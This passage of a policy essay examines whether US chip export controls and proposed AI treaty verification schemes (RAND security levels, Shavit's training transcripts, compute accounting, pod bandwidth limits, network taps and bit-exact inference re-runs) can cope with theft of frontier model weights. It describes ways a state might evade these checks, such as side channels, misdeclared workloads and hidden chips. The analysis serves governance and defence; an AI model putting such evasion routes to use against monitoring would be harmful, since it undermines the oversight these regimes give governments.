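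Most companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply. Two days before the deadline, the Trump administration announced in BIS's *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025) that it was rescinding the rule, arguing that the requirements would have stifled American innovation. According to Steptoe, the administration also argued that the rule had harmed diplomatic relations, and BIS said it would not enforce the rule while preparing a replacement.

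The text stayed in the regulations for another 18 months. *License Exception Artificial Intelligence Authorization (AIA)* in the eCFR, the government's online edition of federal regulations, shows the exception for storing weights abroad still in place on 7 August 2026. The remote-access rule removed it on 19 November, along with the weight control itself and its extension to foreign models, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). The Vanguard USA quotes the new rule's statement that the old one had "never been enforced".

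The replacement is a set of chip controls. Besides limiting remote access, it requires licences to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk that buyers will pass them on, with exceptions for American-owned companies. According to Holland & Knight, shipments to the United Arab Emirates also need licences unless only approved parties are involved. The law firms' summaries include no new control on weights, so the United States seems to have had no export control aimed specifically at weights in December 2026.

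The government has dealt with security separately, through voluntary guidance. In July the National Institute of Standards and Technology published a draft, *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (2026), written with the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* (2026) says the draft responds to the Trump administration's call for technical standards for high-security AI data centres and is meant to lay the groundwork for later guidelines.

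### What chip controls assume about weights

BIS explained in 2025 why it wanted both kinds of control. A hostile country might obtain a model's code, but it could not use the model without the weights, and could not train its own weights without thousands of advanced chips. The argument has three premises:

1. Training a frontier model takes a very large number of advanced chips.
2. Export controls keep the rival from getting that many.
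3. The rival can't obtain the weights of a model that somebody else has trained.

If all three premises are true, the rival has no frontier model. A government that controls only chips still relies on the third premise but does nothing to make it true.

The claim about the number of chips is well supported for now, though better training methods reduce the number needed for a given level of capability. The claim about export controls is weaker, at least for China, which has evidently assembled enough chips for a very large run despite the controls. On Epoch AI's figures, the Horinger data centre alone could repeat Grok 4's training run in a little over four months if its chips worked together as efficiently as Grok 4's did. Newer models may have needed more compute, though, and China would rather have many such sites than one.

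Chip controls can more plausibly delay a rival. BIS aimed for delay when it set limits for approved data-centre companies from countries that were neither close allies nor under an arms embargo. Each company's allowance in a country was meant to support clusters about 12 months behind those needed for the most advanced models. Such a delay is useful only if nobody in the country can steal a current model during those 12 months. A thief who copies the weights on the day a model is released avoids the delay entirely, and one who copies them before release may have the model before the public does.

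Like theft, publication and distillation threaten the third premise. The Diffusion rule allowed developers to publish frontier models. A competitor may also distil a model, and BIS placed no new restrictions on selling access to models abroad. But a developer can choose not to publish, and distillation still requires training. Theft gives a rival the model itself, without the developer's consent.

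Chip controls may also make theft more likely. A government that trains its own model controls every part of it, but one that can't buy enough chips to do this has more reason to steal a model instead. The controls may still be worthwhile, but a state that imposes them should expect more attempts to steal its developers' weights.

### RAND's five security levels

Whether a developer can protect its weights depends on who is trying to steal them. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 RAND report by Nevo, Karpur and colleagues, therefore defines five security levels, each by the strongest class of attacker it should withstand.

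| Level | Should withstand |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs |
| SL2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders |
| SL4 | Routine operations by the leading state hacking organisations |
| SL5 | Those organisations' top-priority operations |

The RAND report identifies 38 distinct ways of attacking a model's weights and estimates how feasible each is for different attackers, according to *Securing AI Model Weights*, a summary by the security company Irregular, whose chief executive co-wrote the report. RAND has since adapted the framework to protecting training methods in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*.

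SL4 and SL5 may involve the same attacker. An intelligence service gives most of its targets limited attention, but it can work for years on the one it wants most and use techniques it would not risk elsewhere. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) describes SL5 attackers as having state-level infrastructure and expertise years ahead of what is publicly known. The aim at SL5 is security that "could plausibly thwart" their operations, which is well short of a guarantee.

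A chip control meant to deny a major power frontier AI probably requires model weights to be secured at SL5. If the control works, the best foreign model becomes one of the most valuable targets for that country's spies, who would probably put more than routine effort into stealing it. SL3 would keep the weights from most criminals, but the chip control does little to restrain criminals, since they couldn't afford a frontier training run anyway.

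A company can also fall to a lower security level without changing anything, because the levels depend on what attackers can do. Nevo warns in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* that AI models will increasingly help attackers with fewer resources. Defenders can use the same models, so it isn't obvious which side will gain more.

### Where developers stood in 2025 and 2026

Developers' own frameworks set targets below SL5. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it applied a security standard intended to stop criminal groups and most other non-state attackers. The standard didn't cover state programmes that specifically targeted the company, so it corresponds to roughly SL3. In the February 2025 revision of its framework, Google DeepMind used RAND's scale directly, recommending SL2 for several dangerous capabilities and SL4 for a model that could fully automate AI research. These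 are targets, and outsiders can't easily check whether the companies met them.

Specialists outside the companies give reasons to doubt that model weights are secure. *Security*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, reports that some developers still kept weights on researchers' own hardware and laptops, though the speaker expected them increasingly to confine weights to data centres. Nevo proposes a national effort to reach SL5, which suggests he thinks the leading companies have not reached it.

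The standards are also unfinished. Thiergart and colleagues published only the first revision of their SL5 standard in May 2026. They argue that frontier developers need standards that are written for AI data centres and let researchers work productively. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* explains that general standards fit badly partly because they concentrate on traffic entering and leaving a building, whereas a training cluster moves enormous volumes of data between its own machines. The study nevertheless proposes adapting existing standards, including the federal one on which BIS based its conditions for storing weights abroad.

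None of this establishes any company's exact security level. Companies have good reasons to keep their defences confidential, and some may have improved a great deal without announcing it. The leading developers could probably resist most criminals but not a determined effort by a major power. If so, the third premise is false for the countries that the chip controls are mainly aimed at.

### What chip controls still do to a thief

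Defenders of chip controls can reasonably reply that chips determine how many copies of a stolen model a state can run and how large a successor it can train. A shortage of chips leaves a rival with weaker models and fewer copies of them, and theft removes only the first disadvantage. If two countries have the same model but one has a fifth as many chips, that country can do about a fifth as much work with it.

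In one respect, theft strengthens the case for chip controls. A chip does more useful work running a frontier model than a mediocre one, so denying a state additional chips holds it back more after it has stolen a frontier model.

This reply holds for controls meant to slow a rival's economy, since a nationwide AI service needs tens of thousands of chips. It also largely holds for controls meant to slow AI research, since running experiments and training a successor model take many chips too.

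Export controls on chips would not stop a major power with stolen weights from gaining one particular dangerous capability, because no realistic control would leave it without the 16 chips that the weapons team needs, or the 50 for the cyber unit. Harder problems may need much more computation per answer, since a model often does better when it can work for longer or make many attempts. But even if the weapons team needed a hundred times as much, 1,600 chips would be enough.

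The Diffusion rule's exemptions permitted enough chips to make a stolen model useful to a thief. Under an exception for small orders, a buyer in most countries outside the arms-embargoed group could receive 26.9 million units of processing performance a year without a licence, or about 1,700 H100s at the conversion used for the remote-access rule. That is far too few to train a frontier model in a reasonable time, but enough to run 30,000 agents on a stolen frontier model. BIS considered the amount too small to present a significant security risk.

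Most countries outside the closest allies could also import up to 790 million units under ordinary licences by the end of 2027, or about 49,000 H100s. That is roughly enough to run the million research agents, not counting the compute for their experiments. BIS set the limits with training in mind and chose not to restrict inference. Approved data centres were barred from training frontier models for certain foreign customers but could still rent them chips for inference. They could not knowingly serve Chinese military or intelligence bodies.

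BIS had a different reason for its stricter controls on China. Since 2022 it had argued that military and intelligence services in certain countries could use even small quantities of advanced chips. That argument applies to a stolen model as much as to one that China trained itself. In practice, though, China already has far more chips than a small military project needs, and new export controls can't take those away.

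### Whether the condition goes unstated

Writers on compute governance have considered weight theft. Sastry and colleagues concede that it could happen, and Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang pair control over chips with protection of weights in their proposals to keep AI from spreading. Thiergart, who is listed first on the SL5 standard, had already called with Scher in 2024 for early work on weight security as part of preparing for international agreements.

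BIS came closest to making security a condition. It warned that the risk of diversion was even greater for weights than for chips, because anyone who obtained weights could copy them and send them anywhere instantly. It thought even one diversion could have extreme consequences, since a terrorist group that obtained the weights might keep the model's full capabilities permanently. These are reasons to protect weights wherever they are, but BIS's export powers did not cover ordinary domestic storage.

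The literature less often discusses how much security each aim requires. A government that wants to limit a rival's economic use of AI can accept some risk of theft, because its chip controls will still restrict much of that use. Chip controls will do almost nothing to keep a rival's weapons scientists from using a particular model, so a government with that aim may need SL5 protection for the weights from the moment they exist.

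American law has tightened controls on chips but still sets no minimum level of security for frontier model weights.

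## Treaties verified by counting chips and training workloads

A treaty could go further than export controls, because governments that sign one can give each other's inspectors access to chips, buildings and staff. In the simplest version, each state promises that nobody on its territory will train a model with more than an agreed number of operations. Inspectors then have to establish that nobody has done so. Three published designs for this begin by accounting for the chips that could have carried out such a training run.

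A state that ran a stolen model would not break that promise, because it would not have trained anything. Inspectors looking for training might still find the model. The designs differ in how likely this is and in whether anyone would recognise what they had found.

### Weight snapshots and training records

*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023), named after a 2022 language model, describes a system with three parts. The first part works on the chip. A large model doesn't fit in one chip's memory, so each chip in a training cluster holds a piece of the weights. At random moments, the chip's firmware (its built-in control software) would pause the work and copy this piece to the owner's storage. It would also compute a hash of the copy, a short code that in practice no other data would produce, and save the hash for inspectors to read later.

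The second part is a record of each training run, which Shavit calls a training transcript. It contains the settings, the training data in the order the model saw them, and full copies of the weights from various points in the run. When inspectors find a hash on a chip, the owner has to supply the matching snapshot and a transcript that leads to it. Repeating the whole run would cost as much as the original, so inspectors would repeat only some stretches. They would take the weights that the owner saved at step i, train them for k more steps on the listed data, and compare the result, W′, with the weights W that the owner saved at step i + k. They would accept the stretch if

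‖W − W′‖ < ε,

where ε is a small allowance for hardware variations, which make two repetitions of the same training drift apart. All this would happen on a cluster that both sides trust and that has no outside connection, so the owner's data and weights would stay secret.

The third part is a directory that would track who owns each AI chip, from the factory through every later sale. Inspectors would pick chips from the directory at random, confirm their serial numbers, read the hashes and look for signs of tampering.

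A small sample is enough to catch a large run, because so many chips take part in it. If m of a country's C chips are involved, and each has a probability q of holding a snapshot from the run, then n inspections a year will find at least one with probability

P = 1 − (1 − qm/C)ⁿ.

Shavit assumes that a chip saves a snapshot every ten days on average and that inspectors look back over 30 days, which makes q about 0.95. A run of 1.27 × 10²⁶ operations, spread over a year, would occupy about 4,000 H100s at full speed. In a country with 100,000 H100s, 60 inspections a year would have a 90% chance of catching it. Shavit also estimates that 232 inspectors could catch runs of about 10²⁵ operations anywhere in a world with ten million chips, each three times as fast as an H100. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that states don't divert nuclear material to weapons, had 280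 inspectors in 2021.

Some of the system doesn't exist yet. In particular, nobody has a proven way to tell a genuine transcript from a carefully forged one, which Shavit leaves as an open problem.

### Whether stolen weights would fail the test

If inspectors sample a chip that is running a stolen model, they find a hash and ask for the transcript. A thief who copied only the finished weights doesn't have one, because the thief never saw the earlier weights or the order of the training data. Shavit would require a transcript for every snapshot that inspectors sample, even from a small run, because a piece of the weights doesn't show how large the run was. Doing little computing therefore wouldn't exempt the thief.

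A thief who fine-tuned a stolen model could produce a genuine record of the fine-tuning, but the record would begin with weights that somebody else had trained. Shavit suggests requiring every run to start from random numbers generated in a known way, so that an owner can't present one long run as several short ones. The same rule would expose a record that starts from a stolen model.

This is a better test for theft than anything in the state laws or the cloud rules because it checks where the weights came from. But many lawful users would also fail it. A hospital that runs an open-weight model has no transcript, so a treaty would have to let it point to the developer's. Inspectors could then download the published model and compare it with the hospital's copy. If the model is closed, they could ask the developer whether it had licensed the user, so a thief who named the true developer would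 alert it to the theft.

All this depends on the treaty applying the test to inference, which Shavit's system does not do. He writes that anyone can copy a finished model's weights undetectably, and puts the spread of such models outside the scope of his work. Some chips would be exempt from saving snapshots until inspectors could reliably tell large training runs from other work. But he mentions inference as a fairly easy case, since the firmware could save snapshots of a running model and inspectors could check them in a similar way. A treaty that adopted this suggestion could catch a thief, unless it exempted chips that only run models, in which case the thief would use those.

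Even with inference included, the same 60 inspections a year would be too few. They would have a 58% chance of finding the 1,500 chips that run 30,000 research agents, if the agents worked all year, but less than a 3% chance of finding a cyber unit's 50 chips and less than a 1% chance of finding a weapons team's 16. To have a 90% chance of finding the cyber unit, inspectors would have to examine about 4,850 chips a year, 80 times as many.

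### Locating chips and accounting for their hours

In November 2024, Scher and Thiergart proposed that states first locate their chips and then show that the known chips are not being used for a large training run. States would declare their data centres and register the chips in them. Inspectors would count a random sample, install cameras and watch what passes through the gates, as the START nuclear arms treaty allowed at certain sites. None of this needs new technology. Later, chips might report their rough location by answering signals from servers around the world, since the delay in a reply limits how far the chip can be from the server.

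Sites with too few chips for a large run would need no further checks, though fairly small sites might have to be checked too if training across several sites improves. At the remaining sites, operators would keep a register of everything their chips do. Inspectors could then re-run parts of the declared work in a data centre that both sides trust. They could also read the code once while a permitted workload is running, record the chips' power draw, and afterwards check only that it stays close to that pattern.

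Some chip-hours will always go unverified, so the operator has to show that there are too few of them for a forbidden run. Scher and Thiergart call this compute accounting. For example, a country might have 100,000 H100s under a treaty that bans runs above 10²⁶ operations.

| Over 100 days | Chip-hours |
|---|---|
| Available (100,000 chips × 2,400 hours) | 240 million |
| Declared by the operators | 230 million |
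| Verified by the inspectors | 216 million |
| Remainder | 24 million |
| Needed for a run of 10²⁶ operations | 94 million |

The remainder consists of 14 million chip-hours that operators declared but inspectors couldn't verify, and 10 million when the chips were supposedly idle. At the rate that Sastry and colleagues assume for an H100, these 24 million chip-hours are enough for a training run of about 2.6 × 10²⁵ operations. That is a little more than GPT-4 took but only about a quarter of the limit, so the country passes. If the same remainder recurred in four successive periods, the total would be 96 million chip-hours, enough for a run at about the limit, so inspectors need to keep a running total as well as check each period.

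A thief would need only a small part of this remainder. Over the same 100 days, the 30,000 research agents would use 3.6 million chip-hours, or 15% of it, and the cyber unit would use 120,000, or 0.5%. To rule out the cyber unit by accounting, inspectors would have to verify 99.95% of the country's chip-hours, compared with 61% to rule out the training run within one period.

Probably no accounting method could be that exact. Scher and Thiergart note that chips often repeat calculations during training to save memory, so a run that the operator describes as 10²⁵ operations may have involved 1.5 × 10²⁵. The difference is about 4.7 million chip-hours, more than the research agents need.

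The thief may not need the unverified remainder. It could truthfully declare its work as inference, and inspectors who re-ran a sample would count those hours as verified. As with rented chips, they would miss the theft unless they also checked which model was running and whether the operator had the right to use it.

### Limits on the links between chips

Scher and Thiergart find physically separating training from inference the most promising method with existing technology. Operators would arrange their chips in pods of, say, 128. Chips in the same pod could exchange data at full speed, but links between pods would be very slow. Inspectors could confirm the arrangement with visits and cameras, without looking at any code.

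The calculation uses Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta published in 2024. When a model is trained on many chips, each pod usually processes different data, and after each batch the pods exchange gradients, the numbers that determine how the weights should change. There is one gradient for each of the 405 billion weights, so at two bytes per gradient, a pod has to send about 810 gigabytes per batch and receive the same amount. Llama's batches took 6.2 seconds, so each pod would have to transfer about 131 gigabytes a second in each direction.

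Training needs about 1.5 million times as much bandwidth as inference. Meta's engineers processed about 5,000 tokens of input a second on 16 chips. At the same rate per chip, a pod of 128 would process 40,000 a second. Seventeen bits are enough to identify any of the roughly 128,000 tokens in the model's vocabulary, so the pod would receive about 85 kilobytes a second.

Researchers have found ways to train with much less communication. Scher and Thiergart allow for exchanges that are a hundred times smaller and a hundred times less frequent, which brings the training requirement down to about 13 megabytes a second. They suggest a limit of 125 kilobytes a second. At that speed, even low-communication training would take about a hundred times longer, but text could still move as fast as inference needs. Loading the Llama model into a pod would take 75 days, so they would let operators switch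 to the fast link occasionally, perhaps once every 48 hours.

The limit allows inference because a treaty that shut down hospitals' software and people's chatbots would have few supporters, but a thief needs inference too. A pod of 128 H100s can hold eight copies of a stolen model with a trillion weights. The cyber unit would need less than half a pod, and the 30,000 research agents would need 12. At the speed assumed earlier, each pod would generate 128,000 tokens a second, which would exceed the limit if all of them left the pod uncompressed. But most of what such agents write is intermediate work, and only the results need to leave the pod. Scher and Thiergart would also like to see chips developed that are useless for training, but a thief could still run a stolen model on them.

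The limit would still hinder a thief who wanted to build a more capable AI from the stolen model. A state that hoped to start an intelligence recursion from a stolen copy, for example, couldn't spread a large experiment over many pods, so its AI agents couldn't test their most ambitious ideas.

Scher and Thiergart also point out that smaller pods could prevent the use of large models. At two bytes per weight, Llama 3.1 405B doesn't fit on a server of eight H100s, so an operator whose pods had only four chips could argue that it wasn't running models of that size. Pods of four would also be too small for the trillion-weight model, which needs a terabyte of memory, unless engineers compressed it heavily. But lawful users would lose access to large models too, and the limit on pod size would have to tighten as newer chips gained memory.

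Inspectors could also watch the fast link whenever it is open, because a stolen model would have to enter the pod then. An inspector who could ask what the operator was loading would have a good chance of catching a thief. But asking would give up the method's main attraction, which is that inspectors never need to know what the operator loads.

### Six layers of verification

*Verifying International Agreements on AI*, by researchers at RAND and elsewhere, combines such methods into a broader scheme. Inspectors have to verify four things: that declared models and their outputs were produced as the operator claims, that those models have the properties the treaty requires, that all the work of known data centres is accounted for, and that nobody has a hidden data centre or a large scattered collection of chips. A cheat would target whichever of these checks is easiest to defeat, so the paper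 proposes six largely independent layers, each of which could in principle do the whole job.

The paper covers uses of thousands of chips for several months. For smaller uses, some layers are likely to work much better than others, according to the paper. The last column below applies its reasoning to a thief with a few dozen chips.

| Layer | What it examines | A stolen model on a few dozen chips |
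|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | The chip's own record of its work | Might reveal it |
| Network taps | Data passing between chips | Might reveal it |
| External sensors | Power use and similar measurements | Too small to stand out |
| Whistleblower programmes | What staff choose to report | Few people know |
| Interviews | What staff say when asked | Few people know |
| National intelligence | Spies and intercepted messages | Depends on a well-placed source |

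The first two layers could reveal small-scale use of stolen weights because they show which code and data a chip handles, whereas a power meter shows only that the chip is busy. But they are the furthest from ready, and they would have to cover the chips the thief uses. The three layers that rely on people could start almost immediately.

The scheme is quite strong against large-scale use of a stolen model. A state that ran a national service on 23,000 chips would have to declare the model and explain how it was made. Since inspectors verify that claim for every large deployment, the state would need a training history for a model it never trained, and registered chips that could have produced it. Shavit's transcript requirement has the same effect, but this scheme covers deployment from the start.

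A research programme with 1,500 chips would fall below the paper's scale of thousands of chips, and the weapons team and cyber unit would fall far below it. The paper accepts this gap, arguing that checking small uses would intrude on ordinary computing and that a high threshold protects against government overreach. But it acknowledges that a frontier model might be dangerous even in small deployments.

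Under all three designs, an operator might try to hide chips, falsify records or disguise one kind of work as another, and the papers discuss countermeasures at length.

### How many missing chips matter

Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) plan their work to detect whether a "significant quantity" of nuclear material has gone missing. A significant quantity is roughly the amount from which a state might be able to make one bomb, allowing for losses during production. It is 8 kilograms of plutonium, or 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium.

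The figure depends on how much processing the material still needs. For low-enriched uranium, which a state would have to enrich further, a significant quantity contains 75 kilograms of uranium-235, and the IAEA aims to detect its loss within a year. For fresh plutonium or highly enriched uranium, it aims to do so within a month, because a state could turn the material into a weapon much sooner.

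An equivalent for AI would be the number of missing chips that would let a state do something the treaty is meant to prevent. A state without a frontier model would need enough chips to train one, but a state with a stolen model would need only enough to run it.

| Use of the missing chips | H100s | Share of a stock of 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Train a model with 10²⁶ operations in a year | 10,700 | 10.7% |
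| Run 30,000 research agents | 1,500 | 1.5% |
| Run a cyber unit's agents | 50 | 0.05% |
| Run a weapons team's agents | 16 | 0.016% |

Theft therefore lowers the significant quantity by a factor of about 7 for the research programme, 200 for the cyber unit and nearly 700 for the weapons team. It also gives inspectors less time. They have up to a year to notice that 10,700 chips are missing, but a thief with 16 chips could have the model working within days. Data centres probably replace more than 16 broken chips out of 100,000 routinely, so a loss of that size wouldn't look suspicious.

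The comparison with nuclear material understates the difficulty in one respect. An inspector can measure how enriched a uranium sample is and look up the corresponding quantity. But inspecting a chip doesn't reveal whether its owner has a stolen model, so the inspector doesn't know which quantity applies to the chips.

As with export controls, how much this matters depends on the treaty's aim. The first row remains the right standard for a treaty meant only to stop anyone from building a more powerful model. The lower rows apply if the parties also want to keep certain actors from obtaining existing capabilities. A successful freeze on training would make theft more rewarding, because no newer model would make the stolen one obsolete.

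### Weight security as early work

Scher and Thiergart anticipated much of this. They say that limits on training may not remain a good proxy for limits on danger, and that international coordination may later have to focus on inference or fine-tuning. They argue that to verify anything about how states use a model, inspectors must know of every running copy and be able to check that each one is under the required oversight. The surest way to know of every copy is to keep the weights inside a few closely watched data centres. They therefore include strong security for weights on a short list of work that must begin early, noting that "this may be the only chance to monitor inference".

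A theft violates the first of their two conditions, and if nobody notices it, the inspectors will still believe they know of every copy. In one of the scenarios Scher and Thiergart use to motivate a treaty, an American company builds a system that can do almost all remote work, and China demands proof that the United States is not racing ahead. The scenario avoids the problem of theft by assuming that no other state has stolen the system.

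A treaty could require each party to protect its most capable models to an agreed standard. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* suggests that chip features and network taps might help to verify security rules inside a cluster, and that employees could report whether their colleagues follow the required practices. But checking compliance would be awkward, because a state that proves to a rival how well it guards its weights also shows the rival what it would have to overcome to steal them.

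Verification itself creates some risk of theft. Shavit's transcripts contain repeated full copies of the weights, possibly terabytes each, which the owner must keep until inspectors have finished with them. The trusted data centre also needs the weights, at least briefly, and each side would worry that the other had tampered with the centre's chips. Scher and Thiergart think building one could take years of joint work for this reason. They also mention stealing a rival's model and testing it, as a possible substitute for inspection, though they would prefer less risky methods.

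Scher and Thiergart estimate that registers, inspections, interviews and whistleblower programmes could all be working within a year, and limits on the links between pods within two. They expect protection against the most capable states' hackers to take many years. If governments reached an agreement in a hurry, after an accident or an attack, they could verify that nobody was training a new model well before they could stop anyone from stealing existing ones.

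## Treaties verified by checking which models run

A thief who runs a stolen model can truthfully declare the work as inference, and inspectors who only account for chip-hours will accept it. To catch the thief, they also need to know which model ran. Under another kind of treaty, each party would keep a declared model inventory, a register of the models it may run, and inspectors would check the work of its declared chips against the register.

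The most detailed design for such checks comes from MIRI. Cankaya's June 2026 working paper, *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, assumes that two rival states distrust each other's chips, software and staff. Cankaya expects that aggregate figures, such as the FLOP in a training run or the share of chips doing inference, would reveal too little to catch a determined cheat. His system would instead record evidence of every piece of work and check a random sample afterwards.

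### Recording what the chips do

Cankaya would put inference chips in pods of perhaps a few hundred and let each pod communicate with the outside only over monitored links. A network tap on each link copies the traffic and computes hashes of it, the same kind of short code that Shavit's system uses for weights. Only the hashes go to the other state, while the prompts, answers and model stay in the building.

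Each hash commits the operator to its record, because the operator can't later find different data that produce the same hash. The other state can't read the data from the hash. The operator stores the traffic and a list of which stretch belongs to which request, and doesn't know in advance which stretches the other state will ask about.

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes placing a tap on every wire that carries information between a cluster and the outside world. Each tap would send out hashes of that information. The design avoids relying on any chip that both sides would have to trust, because Cankaya thinks it is extremely hard to prove that a complex chip contains no hidden sabotage. A simple glass splitter sends the tap's output to both states, so the operator can recompute the hashes and confirm that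 the tap sent nothing else. Guards, cameras and sensors would be needed to make sure nobody bypasses the taps.

### One check from start to finish

Suppose one state declares Model A and enters a hash of its weights in the inventory. A customer sends the model a rental contract and asks for a summary. The contract passes the tap on its way into the pod, the summary passes it on the way out, and the other state stores the hashes of both.

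Months later, the other state happens to pick that stretch of traffic. The operator brings the stored contract and summary to a sealed facility in the same building, together with Model A's weights and the technical details needed to repeat the work. The facility contains at least three separate computer systems, one trusted by each state and one by a third party. Only a few controlled links connect them to the outside.

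Each system hashes the stored data and compares the result with the hashes from the tap. It then runs Model A on the contract. If the new summary is identical to the recorded one, the operator has told the truth about the model. The systems can also screen the text for forbidden uses. If their conclusions match, a minimal result leaves the building.

If the operator had secretly used a stolen model, Model A would almost certainly word the summary differently, and the check would fail. But a mismatch doesn't prove cheating, because the operator may have recorded a technical detail wrongly or a chip may have malfunctioned. A missing or altered record is more serious, because it means the operator has failed to produce the data it committed to. If the three systems disagree, no result is released and the parties investigate. Cankaya leaves the rules for investigations to negotiators, but warns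 that a treaty would collapse if governments treated every technical fault as a violation.

### Rounding errors and false alarms

Even an honest re-run can give a different answer, because chips round their results and the order in which they add numbers affects the total. With three significant digits, 100 + 0.4 + 0.4 comes to 100 if a chip adds from left to right, since 100.4 rounds back to 100 each time. If it adds the two small numbers first, the total is 100.8, which rounds to 101. Such differences are usually too small to change a language model's text, but occasionally two possible tokens are almost tied and a rounding error changes which one the model picks. The rest of the text then differs too.

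If inspectors tolerate small differences and check only whether the declared model was likely to have produced the recorded text, a cheat could use that tolerance to hide information or unreported work. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (Cankaya, 2026) therefore tries to reproduce the rounding errors exactly. Cankaya found that two widely used inference programs give the same result every time under the same conditions, provided they avoid operations whose result depends on which parts of the chip finish first.

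To repeat the calculation elsewhere, inspectors need to know the type of chip, the exact weights, the software versions, how the operator divided the model among chips, and how many requests the chips processed together. Only the last of these changes from moment to moment, and it is a single number. Models also pick tokens partly at random, so the operator has to save whatever determined those choices. With this information, Cankaya's software reproduced the results bit for bit across several types of Nvidia chip without using identical hardware. Rounding errors can therefore be evidence of which hardware and software did the work.

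His software is a proof of concept that he has not optimised for speed. Nobody has built the complete system, so nobody has measured how often it would flag an honest operator or miss a dishonest one. The published detection rates are calculations that assume a false workload always fails its check. They use the same sampling formula as Shavit's inspections, with the share of false workloads as the chance that a single check finds one.

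Cankaya expects automated systems to screen millions of workloads a day. The table assumes one million a day in a country with 100,000 chips. It also assumes that the thief runs a stolen model under another model's name, and that the thief's share of the workloads equals its share of the chips.

| Use of the stolen model | Share of workloads | Checks for a 95% chance of detection | Time needed |
|---|---|---|---|
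| Research, 1,500 chips | 1.5% | 199 | 17 seconds |
| Cyber unit, 50 chips | 0.05% | 5,990 | 9 minutes |
| Weapons team, 16 chips | 0.016% | 18,700 | 27 minutes |

This is much better than inspecting chips by hand. Even a weapons team would produce about 160 failed checks a day. At an error rate of one in 10,000, honest work would add only about 100 false alarms a day, too few to hide them. Random faults would also tend to be scattered across the country's chips, whereas the thief's failures would keep coming from the same few pods. A party that wants to remain in the treaty can't risk being caught even once, so the checks could deter it even if they missed most violations.

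### Proving only that nobody is training

Re-running a workload on a rival's computers could expose the operator's secrets. *Verifiable constraints on frontier training via proofs of compartmentalization* (2026) proposes revealing less by proving only that a data centre isn't conducting a frontier training run. A workload is compartmentalized if it consists of separate tasks, each with a small input, a small output and limited computation. The paper argues that inference naturally has this property and that frontier training can't have it, even with an algorithm designed to deceive inspectors.

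The operator would first commit to a frozen version of the weights and the inference software. It would then have to show that anyone with the frozen version could reproduce any output using a small amount of additional data and computation. For example, a prompt of a million tokens is about 2 megabytes, at 17 bits per token, and a model with 50 billion active weights takes roughly 10¹⁷ operations to process it.

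Training the same model on a trillion tokens, a small amount by current standards, would take about 2 terabytes of data and 3 × 10²³ operations, a million times as much data as the prompt and three million times as much computation. Dividing the run into small steps wouldn't bring it under the limits, because each step needs the weights produced by the previous one. Those updated weights aren't in the frozen version, so the operator would have to count them as input, along with the other numbers that training carries forward. For a model with a trillion weights, this adds up to about 10 to 20 terabytes, five to ten million times the size of the prompt.

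The gap is wide enough to leave inspectors a large margin for error. But a stolen model would pass the test, because the thief's inference is as compartmentalized as anyone else's. The frozen version could be the stolen model, and the protocol lets the operator keep it secret. The test therefore works well for enforcing a ban on training, but it is poor at detecting theft unless the treaty also requires the frozen version to match a model in the inventory.

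### What the checks would catch

Cankaya's system is best at catching a stolen model that is run under the name of an approved one. The re-run uses the declared weights, which won't reproduce the stolen model's answers. The thief could instead leave the work out of the record and send the answers out by a route that avoids the taps, such as radio signals or the power supply. Cankaya thinks shielding and deliberate noise could hold such leaks below a few kilobits a second, but not stop them entirely.

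That limit is much more effective against training than against a small team of users. One kilobit a second can carry about five million tokens a day, more than a weapons team could read. Loading the weights would be harder, since a one-terabyte model would take about 250 years at that speed. The thief would have to bring them in over a tapped link, by hand past the guards, or before monitoring began. To find a model already hidden in a pod, inspectors could fill the pod's memory with random data, leaving no space for anything else, and then ask for samples back. Cankaya estimates that this would take tens of minutes for the chips' working memory and hours for the drives.

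A thief would have a better chance of hiding a stolen model by declaring it as their own work. Every re-run would match, because the declared model did produce the answers. A safety test before approval wouldn't reveal the theft either, since a copy performs as well as the original. If the original's owner had registered its weights by the same method, an exact copy would be caught because its hash would match, but even slight fine-tuning would change the hash. The inventory therefore has to include evidence of where each model came from.

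One of the rules Cankaya suggests for rival states would have developers record a hash of every saved version of a model, and of the training data used between versions, while training is still going on. An independent body would store the hashes without seeing the files. As with Shavit's transcripts, a thief who took only the finished weights would have no such record and couldn't backdate one. The treaty would still need selected stretches of training to be re-run, because a hash shows only that a file existed, not that it contains part of a real training run.

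Nobody can create this kind of record for models that developers finished before the treaty. Those models would make up most of the first inventory, and a thief could list a stolen one among them. The parties could look for copies by comparing the weights of all the older models, since a fine-tuned copy's weights are usually close to the original's, while those of separately trained models aren't. But the comparison would require bringing the weights together in one place. Cankaya prefers to keep each party's weights in that party's own buildings, and a government would be reluctant to bring its best model to a facility the suspected thief also uses.

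These checks don't cover a thief who uses undeclared chips. No tap records the work, so inspectors have nothing to sample or re-run, and they must first find the site.

### Existing models under the MIRI draft and Plan A

Two broader plans would use checks on chips to stop the development of superintelligence. MIRI's 2025 draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, would prohibit training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and require approval and monitoring for those between 10²² and 10²⁴. A coalition led by the United States and China would enforce the limits and restrict research into better training methods. People could keep using current AI systems, so inspectors would first determine whether chips were running existing models or training new ones.

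Many existing models were trained with more compute than the limit allows. Training DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and training Grok 4 took about 500 times the limit. A state that had no such model when the treaty began could never lawfully train one, so theft would be one of the few ways it could get one.

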